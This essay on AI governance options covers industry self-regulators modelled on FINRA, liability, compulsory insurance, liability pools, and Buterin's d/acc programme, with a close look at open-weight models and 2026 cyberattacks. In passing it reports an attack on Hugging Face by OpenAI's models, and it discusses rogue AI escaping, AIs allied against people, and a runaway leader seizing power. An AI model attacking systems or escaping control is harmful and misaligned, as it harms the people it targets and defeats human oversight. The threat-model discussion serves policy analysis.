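Many proposals in 2026 copied the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokerage firms and is funded by them. It can investigate firms, fine them and exclude them from the market, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A contributor to Lawfare, a legal publication, proposed an AI version in April, and Google adopted the structure in June. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, followed with his own plan on 14 July. Within three days, Bloomberg reported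 that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

According to Axios, the body Hassabis proposed would start with voluntary reviews of models before release, and these reviews could later become a condition for selling a model. Its supporters argue that a body close to the industry could bind every company and update its rules faster than Congress or a federal agency.

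Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cites a report by The Information that the three companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. They now plan to start their own body without federal oversight by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that ignored it.

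The companies' own policy documents differ more than their joint project suggests. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared five of them:

| Company | Check before release | Outside audits | Could the government block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests frontier models | Yes, with measures such as random assignment to keep assessors independent | Yes, if it poses a significant risk of catastrophe |
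| Google | The developer certifies its own model to an industry-funded body that the government supervises | Yearly, by established audit firms | No general power to block |
| OpenAI | The federal testing centre becomes the main testing body | Yes, required by state laws | Not addressed |
| Microsoft (2023) | A new regulator licenses the model | Part of licensing | Yes, by refusing a licence |
| Meta | None, but the government gets partly trained models and technical staff | Not mentioned | No |

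Under Google's plan, auditors would at first mainly check whether a company had followed its own stated process, so a company could pass by promising little and doing it. Anthropic's random assignment of assessors addresses the more serious problem that assessors may be lenient with a company they depend on for their next contract.

Critics on the right and the left dislike the industry's plan for similar reasons. Strom (2026), in *The 'AI Regulator' The Companies Are Agitating for Is...the AI Companies*, writes for the conservative site HotAir that AI companies are stoking fear to gain control, and that making them liable for harm would curb recklessness better than regulation would. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, writes in the left-leaning New Republic that Trump is a fool to reject regulation, but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it.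 In their letter to the Senate, ARI and its allies also propose making independent audits compulsory. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulators in AI, as long as they don't replace public oversight.

Some people who distrust government prefer a private body. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) suggests that a self-regulator may suit AI because the technology moves faster than federal rulemaking. It notes that the newspaper had published an article a year earlier attacking self-regulators as opaque private bodies with powers that belong in government.

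But a private regulator with real powers would probably need government backing. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution probably doesn't let a private body make such a decision alone. Cato Institute (2026) describes how the SEC has gradually taken over authority from the self-regulators it supervises. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in June, the president can probably dismiss the heads of any agency that supervises an AI equivalent of FINRA. That would give him influence over the private regulator too, though he would have to exercise it through more people.

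### Who pays the checker

Credit rating agencies show how badly private checking can fail. Agencies such as Moody's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors paid for the grades until about 1970, when the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. From 1975 the SEC used the ratings of recognised agencies in its rules, and other regulators did the same, so many issuers had little choice but to buy a rating. A bank with a new mortgage security could approach several agencies and hire the one that offered the best grade.

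In 2006 Moody's gave its top grade to 30 mortgage securities every working day, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis. It later downgraded 83% of that year's top-rated securities. The banks that wanted high grades could dismiss the agency, but the investors who lost money could not. A 2006 law barred the SEC from regulating how agencies reached their ratings. Standard & Poor's paid $1.375 billion to settle government lawsuits in 2015, and Moody's paid $864 million in 2017, about a decade after the ratings.

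In Hadfield and Clark's market, companies would have to buy oversight but could choose who provides it, as with credit ratings. The government would judge the results, but these could look fine until something went wrong, as mortgage ratings did until house prices fell. Having someone else choose the provider would probably protect the public better. In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to issuers, but the final law only required a study, and the SEC never adopted the idea.

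In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a similar reform of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. A second team can also repeat a test on an AI model if the developer keeps a copy of the exact model tested.

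The American nuclear industry has a better record of checking itself, even though the companies pay for the inspections. Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, regularly inspect and grade every plant. The institute shares the grades with the industry's chief executives, and the plants' common insurer uses them to set premiums. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000, although better equipment and government rules also played a part.

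The institute could embarrass executives, but it sometimes needed the government's backing. It complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the owner's board a damning assessment, after which the company's president resigned and its chairman retired early. Neither the institute nor the government prevented a near-disaster at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid.

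The political scientist Joseph Rees called the nuclear companies "hostages of each other", because an accident at one could close them all. AI companies are in a somewhat similar position, since the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models led to demands for rules on every AI company. But most electricity companies were local monopolies in 1979 and lost nothing by helping one another. AI companies compete for the same customers, and few would want a rival's engineers inspecting their unreleased models.

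FINRA's history is less encouraging. In 1996 the SEC found that its predecessor had failed to police dealers who kept trading costs artificially high, and the settlement required more public representation in its governance. According to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), FINRA has asked the SEC to let the industry hold a majority on its board. An AI oversight body that began with a public majority could make the same request once people had forgotten why that majority mattered.

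### When companies choose the yardstick

Companies can also agree to limit themselves. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed capability limits that would change over time. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and improving to one in five lowers it to 5. The limit would set a perplexity that no model could go below until the safeguards were ready. Calculating perplexity takes little computation, but the companies would have to agree on which text to use, because every model predicts some texts better than others.

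Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that a perplexity limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. A company could use this to make a model much better at hacking, for example, and stay within the limit because the model was no better at predicting ordinary text.

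A rival with the relevant expertise published a serious criticism within four days, so the exchange shows one advantage of letting companies take part. But each company has a reason to favour a measure that doesn't disrupt its own plans, and both can ignore the result if they disagree with it. Hadfield and Clark would have the government choose the outcome. For a technical measure like this, the government would need advice from the companies, but it could let independent testers choose the final tests and keep some of them secret until after training.

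### Liability as regulation after the fact

Liability means that people who cause harm have to pay for it. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, even though the law doesn't tell it which tests to run. In most cases the victim must prove that the company was careless. Under strict liability, the victim only has to prove that the product or activity caused the harm, which is easier than proving carelessness when the evidence is inside a laboratory.

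Legal liability appeals to people who fear regulators because the president can't dismiss the judges who enforce it, and developers don't need permission to release a model. Liability can still be abused, as when a state attorney general sues a company over its chatbot's opinions. A liability law could limit such abuse by covering only physical injury, property damage and financial loss.

Buterin's January 2025 essay, which proposed the soft pause, discussed whether users, deployers (companies that offer an AI service) or developers should pay for harm an AI causes. He thinks making users liable creates the best incentives, since they decide what the AI does. If users pay for the harm, they will want AI that does what they ask, and developers will have less reason to build systems that act on their own. Companies will also have less reason to spy on their customers or publish only closed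 models, which they might do if any misuse could bankrupt them.

Many users couldn't pay for the damage if they were held liable for a catastrophe, and some are anonymous. Buterin replies that the average business customer has money and would demand safe products, but he accepts that someone richer must also be responsible, so he supports liability for deployers and developers too. He doubts that this would do much harm to open-weight models, partly because the most powerful models will probably be closed anyway. He also suggests making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure that equipment.

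Even developers could not pay for all the harm in the worst cases. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. A safety measure that costs $1 billion and halves the risk would cut the expected harm from $10 billion to $5 billion, but it would cut the company's own expected loss only from $100 million to $50 million. A company that cared only about money would not adopt it. Larger companies have more to lose, but much of their value is expected future profit, which might disappear after a disaster and leave little to compensate the victims.

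In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy, in which courts would award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. If such accidents are a thousand times as common as a trillion-dollar disaster, an extra $1 billion for each one would make the company's expected payments match the expected harm. But a jury would have to guess that ratio, and the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the actual damage, or $90 million for a $10 million accident.

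### Compulsory insurance and its limit

A law could instead require developers to carry insurance for more than their total assets. Insurers would have to pay for accidents, so they would want to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. They would then act as private regulators, and having their own money at stake would make them less likely than a rating agency to overlook a problem.

The insurer's incentive to prevent harm depends on the amount of cover. If the company with $10 billion buys $10 billion of cover, the expected payout is still only $100 million, and the insurer has no more reason to worry about the other $990 billion than the company had. With $100 billion of cover, the expected payout rises to $1 billion, a tenth of the expected harm. Full cover would cost at least $10 billion, which is everything the company owns.

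No insurer would sell full cover for an AI catastrophe. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had about $700 billion of capital worldwide in 2024, and they need it for hurricanes and earthquakes too. Insurers also set prices using past losses, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. They make money by covering accidents that happen separately, but one flaw in a popular model could hurt thousands of customers at once. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. Requiring full cover would therefore amount to a ban, and an official with the power to set the required amount could use it to shut a company down.

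American nuclear liability law offers a compromise. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, each plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, all the reactor owners contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Every owner therefore has a financial reason to care about the others' safety. But the law caps their liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any remaining damage. Japan estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost about $190 billion, roughly twelve times as much as the American pool.

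AI companies could form a larger liability pool. If each of the five leading developers owed up to $50 billion for an accident at any of them, victims could receive up to $250 billion, and the companies would have a strong reason to inspect one another. They would also have a reason to exclude new firms that they considered risky or saw as competition, so an outside body would have to decide who could join. The pool would cover only a quarter of the damage from a trillion-dollar disaster, so it could not replace the power to stop a model before it causes harm.

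## Spreading AI and defensive technology instead of controlling it

Licences, audits and liability act on the people who build AI. Buterin's programme, d/acc, which he introduced in *My techno-optimism* (2023), mostly tries to make everyone else harder to attack and harder to rule. "Acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. The name is a response to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology in general to advance as fast as possible. Buterin shares much of its enthusiasm but thinks people should choose which technologies to speed up.

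He favours technologies that help defenders more than attackers and that spread power instead of concentrating it. An air filter does both. A state database of everyone's movements might slow an epidemic, but it concentrates power. Cheap attack drones for everybody would spread power, but they would also help attackers.

Buterin thinks the two aims support each other. He partly credits mountains for the survival of Switzerland, which leaves much to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. In his January 2025 essay, he warned that where attack is easy, people live in constant danger until someone offers to protect them and then stays in charge permanently.

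Buterin's preference for better defences over better punishments comes partly from a failed experiment. Gitcoin Grants, a scheme that funds projects around Ethereum, had given a lot of money to some popular Twitter personalities, and other users objected. Buterin suggested letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, and many users hated it. He concluded that groups without a central authority find it very hard to agree on whom to punish. Making computers more secure avoids some of these arguments, because fewer hackers get in and there are fewer people to track down and punish.

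It isn't always clear which technologies are defensive. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that many countries describe even their nuclear weapons as defensive. AI is particularly hard to classify because the same model can help engineers repair a security flaw or help thieves exploit it.

### Three defences that need no trusted authority

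In biology, the simplest example is clean indoor air. A filter removes some of the virus that a sick person breathes out before anyone else breathes it in. The owner of a building can install one without knowing who is ill, and nobody can use it to track visitors. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, so that one case leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If filters halve transmission, the tenth round has about 58. If masks cut the remaining transmission by 40%, each person infects 0.9 others and the outbreak dies out.

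Buterin imagines something like this in 2042, with pocket devices that detect a new virus in the air and open-source vaccines that any modern medical facility can make. Current defences fall well short of that. In 2023 ASHRAE, an engineering society, published a standard for limiting airborne infection in buildings, but most owners don't have to follow it. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall, has paid for research on open-source vaccines and germ-killing ultraviolet light. Large vaccine programmes still depend on governments, and in August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth about $500 million.

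Computer security has advanced further. A programmer can write a mathematical proof that software obeys a stated rule, such as never reading memory it shouldn't. Anyone can check the proof with a small program, so users don't have to trust whoever wrote the software. Such proofs used to be extremely laborious, and the one for the core of an operating system called seL4 took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover only the properties somebody thought to state. The model was also closed and belonged to a single company, which is a little awkward for d/acc.

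*My techno-optimism* praises Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts. An algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, then favours notes that raters with opposing viewpoints agree are helpful. Suppose 80% of raters lean left and 20% lean right. If 90% of the left and 10% of the right approve of one note, it has the approval of 74% of all raters. If 70% of each side approve of another, the first note would win a simple vote, but Community Notes would favour the second.

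X publishes the code and ratings behind Community Notes, so outsiders can check the results, although the company's owner could still change the system or close it. Meta began replacing its American fact-checkers with a similar system in 2025. The method works only where opponents agree on something. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that more than 90% of the notes users wrote on X were never published.

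### Who pays for defence?

Good defensive technology often earns its makers little. Nielsen notes that the companies behind the Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he criticises d/acc for not explaining how to change the market so that safety is profitable.

Buterin answered in 2025 with ways to fund public goods without a central planner. One is quadratic funding, in which a pool of donated money tops up small gifts. A project's total is the sum of the square roots of its gifts, squared. If 100 people give $1 each, the project gets $10,000, while a project with a single $100 gift gets $100. The formula favors broad support, but one person can exploit it by splitting a gift among fake donors. Buterin also admits that it can become a popularity contest in which obscure but essential software gets nothing.

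In his newer scheme, deep funding, jurors answer smaller questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models fill in the comparisons that the jurors don't have time for, and models that match the jurors' answers get more weight. This could distribute money more sensibly, but the money still has to come from donors. Gitcoin has distributed tens of millions of dollars over several years, far less than the US government withdrew from vaccine research in one announcement. A defensive technology programme may therefore still need tax funding, even if its supporters distrust the state.

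### Many AIs, and models that nobody can switch off

Buterin calls a world of many competing AIs "polytheistic AI". He told 80,000 Hours that every country might have its own AI, and perhaps every company and person. If one AI tried to take over, the others could resist, much as rival states do now. The idea appeals to people who trust no one with a monopoly. Buterin ran nine online polls on whether to delay advanced AI by ten years or let a single group monopolise it, and a majority chose delay every time. Nielsen replies that this is unsurprising, since many of Buterin's followers like currencies that no state controls.

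Open-weight models are the most practical form of this protection. When Lutnick's June order led Anthropic to take Claude Fable offline, every customer lost access for more than two weeks. A business running a downloaded model on its own machines would have kept its access, and the model's developer couldn't have raised the price. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* suggests that if AI becomes central to the economy, open weights could make the difference between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs".

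The protection has limits. Large models need expensive chips, which many people would have to rent from a cloud company that a government can pressure. Nielsen also doubts that open software gives ordinary people much control, because few have the skill or money to change it.

Having many AIs also helps less if they all fail together. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin criticised a scenario in which AI kills everyone. He argued that if AI becomes powerful enough to cure ageing, defenders will have extraordinary tools too. A commenter in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, replied that AIs would design those tools in the scenario, and that the best AIs, already allied against people, could design them badly. The commenter added that even hundreds of companies might not help if they all trained their models on similar data with similar methods.

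Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, reports that most of the technology giants backed an open letter against banning open-weight models. Anthropic replied that it had never asked for a ban, but wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Iaso calls that a ban in practice, but whether it is depends on the test. Anyone can train a downloaded model to stop refusing requests, so a rule that safeguards must withstand determined attacks would exclude nearly every capable open model. A rule based on what a model can do without safeguards would allow the less dangerous ones.

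### When a small lead becomes a monopoly

Buterin himself gives the best argument against polytheistic AI. He told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead pulls away.

The philosopher Toby Ord uses an equation that covers both cases. Let x be an AI's capability, and let it grow at the rate

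dx/dt = k·xᵖ

With p = 1, growth is exponential. With p = 2, doubling an AI's capability quadruples the speed at which it improves, perhaps because better AI does better AI research. In one example, two companies start with capabilities of 1.1 and 1.0, and k = 1.

| Time | Exponential growth (p = 1): leader and follower | Ratio | Growth with the square (p = 2): leader and follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
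| 0 | 1.10 and 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.10 and 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.81 and 1.65 | 1.10 | 2.44 and 2.00 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 and 2.46 | 1.10 | 110 and 10 | 11 |

The p = 2 figures come from the solution x = x₀/(1 − x₀t), where x₀ is the starting level. In this solution, the leader's capability becomes infinite at time 0.91, which can't happen in reality. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that growth of this kind would probably end once rounds of improvement can't get any shorter. But an elevenfold lead might be enough to seize power before then. With p = ½, followers gain ground instead, and the leader's 10% advantage shrinks to about 5% by time 2.

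In both halves of the table, the follower stays less than a tenth of a time unit behind. The gap in months can therefore stay the same while the gap in power becomes enormous. A sudden discovery would be worse, and Buterin gives the example of one that multiplies compute by a hundred.

Buterin debated Guillaume Verdon, who founded the company Extropic and is better known in e/acc as Beff Jezos, on how to prevent a monopoly. The debate appeared in March as a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) and again in April as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). a16z is Andreessen Horowitz, which helped launch the political fund against strict AI rules. Verdon argued for going faster because he saw progress as the only path forward, while Buterin argued for accelerating selectively to avoid concentrating power or losing control.

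The wider e/acc argument is that safety rules would leave AI to the state and a few large companies, while fast, open competition would give everyone else the means to resist. But general speed does nothing to prevent a monopoly. If both companies in the example improved twice as fast, the leader would still reach 110 when the follower reached 10, only in half the time. Openness might prevent one, because a follower who can copy the leader's methods may catch up, but Buterin already supports a good deal of openness. The selective defence he favours reduces what a leader can do with its advantage, though it doesn't close the gap. Even a vastly better hacker gains little against software that has no exploitable flaws, but faster progress leaves less time to write such software.

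In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) describes a fallback called Plan C for a world that can't agree on a pause. Safety-minded companies would stay as far ahead as possible, stop together just short of superintelligence, and use their lead to make it safe. They would release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if the race can't be stopped.

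Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this is in practice the same as openly nationalist plans to win the race, because both assume that "we are the good guys". He would rather rely on methods that work better for good people than for bad ones. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he also suggests splitting model weights, presumably so that no single holder could run the model. His objection to self-appointed guardians is sound. But if leads really do grow explosively, a careful company that drops out of the race gives the lead to someone else, and d/acc does not fully solve that problem.

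### Open models and cyberattacks in 2026

The gap between publicly released models has been shrinking. StationLM's *Jordan Schneider Thinks the Real AI Race Is About Compute, Not Models* puts Chinese open-weight models five to six months behind, down from 12 to 18 months. If costs fall tenfold each year, as Hanson estimated, a five-month delay means paying about 2.6 times as much for the same work, which many users could afford. This doesn't look like Buterin's worst case, although leading companies also have stronger unreleased models.

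The best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American who wants a model that no government controls depends on both the Chinese and American governments for the next version. Neither government can take back copies already downloaded. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and by early December the model led the open models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Alibaba launched its flagship that month without publishing the weights. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discusses whether President Xi Jinping's commitment to open source will last, and one of its scenarios is full nationalisation. Lawfare reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of secretly training on the outputs of American models, and that the Treasury Secretary raised the possibility of sanctions.

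Attackers have used the same freedom. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of break-ins in the first 16 days of October, a daily rate at least seven times that in spring, and that AI probably played a part in many of them.

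Filtering the training data doesn't solve the problem. The Next Web reported that Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks before training K3.1 Pro. The model's score on a hacking test dropped from 90.5% to 81%, which was still far above its predecessor's 33%.

Defenders using AI kept up with attackers in some respects. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and its developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. News of the flaws had leaked early, so the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to help investigate the attack by OpenAI's models, according to the Council on Foreign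 Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute*.

The slow part is getting everybody to install the fixes. Suppose a flaw affects a million servers, and owners update a quarter of the remaining vulnerable servers each day. After a week, about 133,000 are still open to attack. The British agency said the autumn attacks were faster and cheaper but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. So the defences mostly existed, but many victims probably hadn't adopted them.

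Defenders sometimes need a head start. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that after AI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, the US government and eight large companies urged everyone to move quickly to newer methods. He warns that such discoveries could have terrifying consequences if closed American models did not have a large lead. This is a difficulty for d/acc because many of its own tools rely on cryptography.

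### Where spreading AI helps, where it hurts, and why Buterin wants a brake

Spreading AI works best against dangers that come from having a single supplier. A company can't cut off a critic who has a copy of the model, and a president can't make every copy favour him. It also works fairly well where victims can protect themselves, as with ordinary cybercrime.

Spreading AI works badly where one attacker is enough to do great harm. If 50 million people can run a model and one in ten million wants to start a pandemic, five such people have its help. A company that runs the model on its own servers can refuse them, keep records and close their accounts, but The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* points out that nobody can do any of this to users who have downloaded the weights. The evidence that models help beginners is weaker than the fear suggests. In a laboratory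 trial with 153 novices, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that AI models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed a core set of biology tasks. But models have improved greatly since then, and a trained biologist may gain more from them than a novice.

Spreading AI has mixed effects on the risk from rogue AI. Other AIs might help to contain one that escapes, but nobody can recall it if copies are running in a hundred countries, and competition gives every developer a reason to hurry. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* notes that defenders must obey the law while an attacker needn't, and that a decisive victory in one domain could be enough for the attacker. Defenders therefore have to succeed in every domain. If they have a 95% chance of succeeding in each of four independent domains, their chance of succeeding in all four is only 81%.

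Nielsen finds d/acc very sensible if there are no "recipes for ruin", his name for the easily made, civilisation-destroying technologies in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis. If they do exist, he thinks the only sensible protection is for nobody to learn the recipes, and spreading powerful AI makes it more likely that somebody will.

These are good reasons to slow some things down, and Buterin partly accepts them. The criticism of his 2023 essay that he found most compelling was that filters, vaccines and secure software might take decades, while superintelligence could arrive within a few years. He therefore accepts liability and the soft pause. He thought a year of emergency effort could easily achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency.

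He also called both measures "temporary stopgaps" until people put better defences in place. Liability would push owners to install the fixes that many victims of the autumn attacks probably lacked. The pause would give people time to build defences that don't exist yet. If they didn't use that time, they would face the same AI a year or two later, running on cheaper machines.
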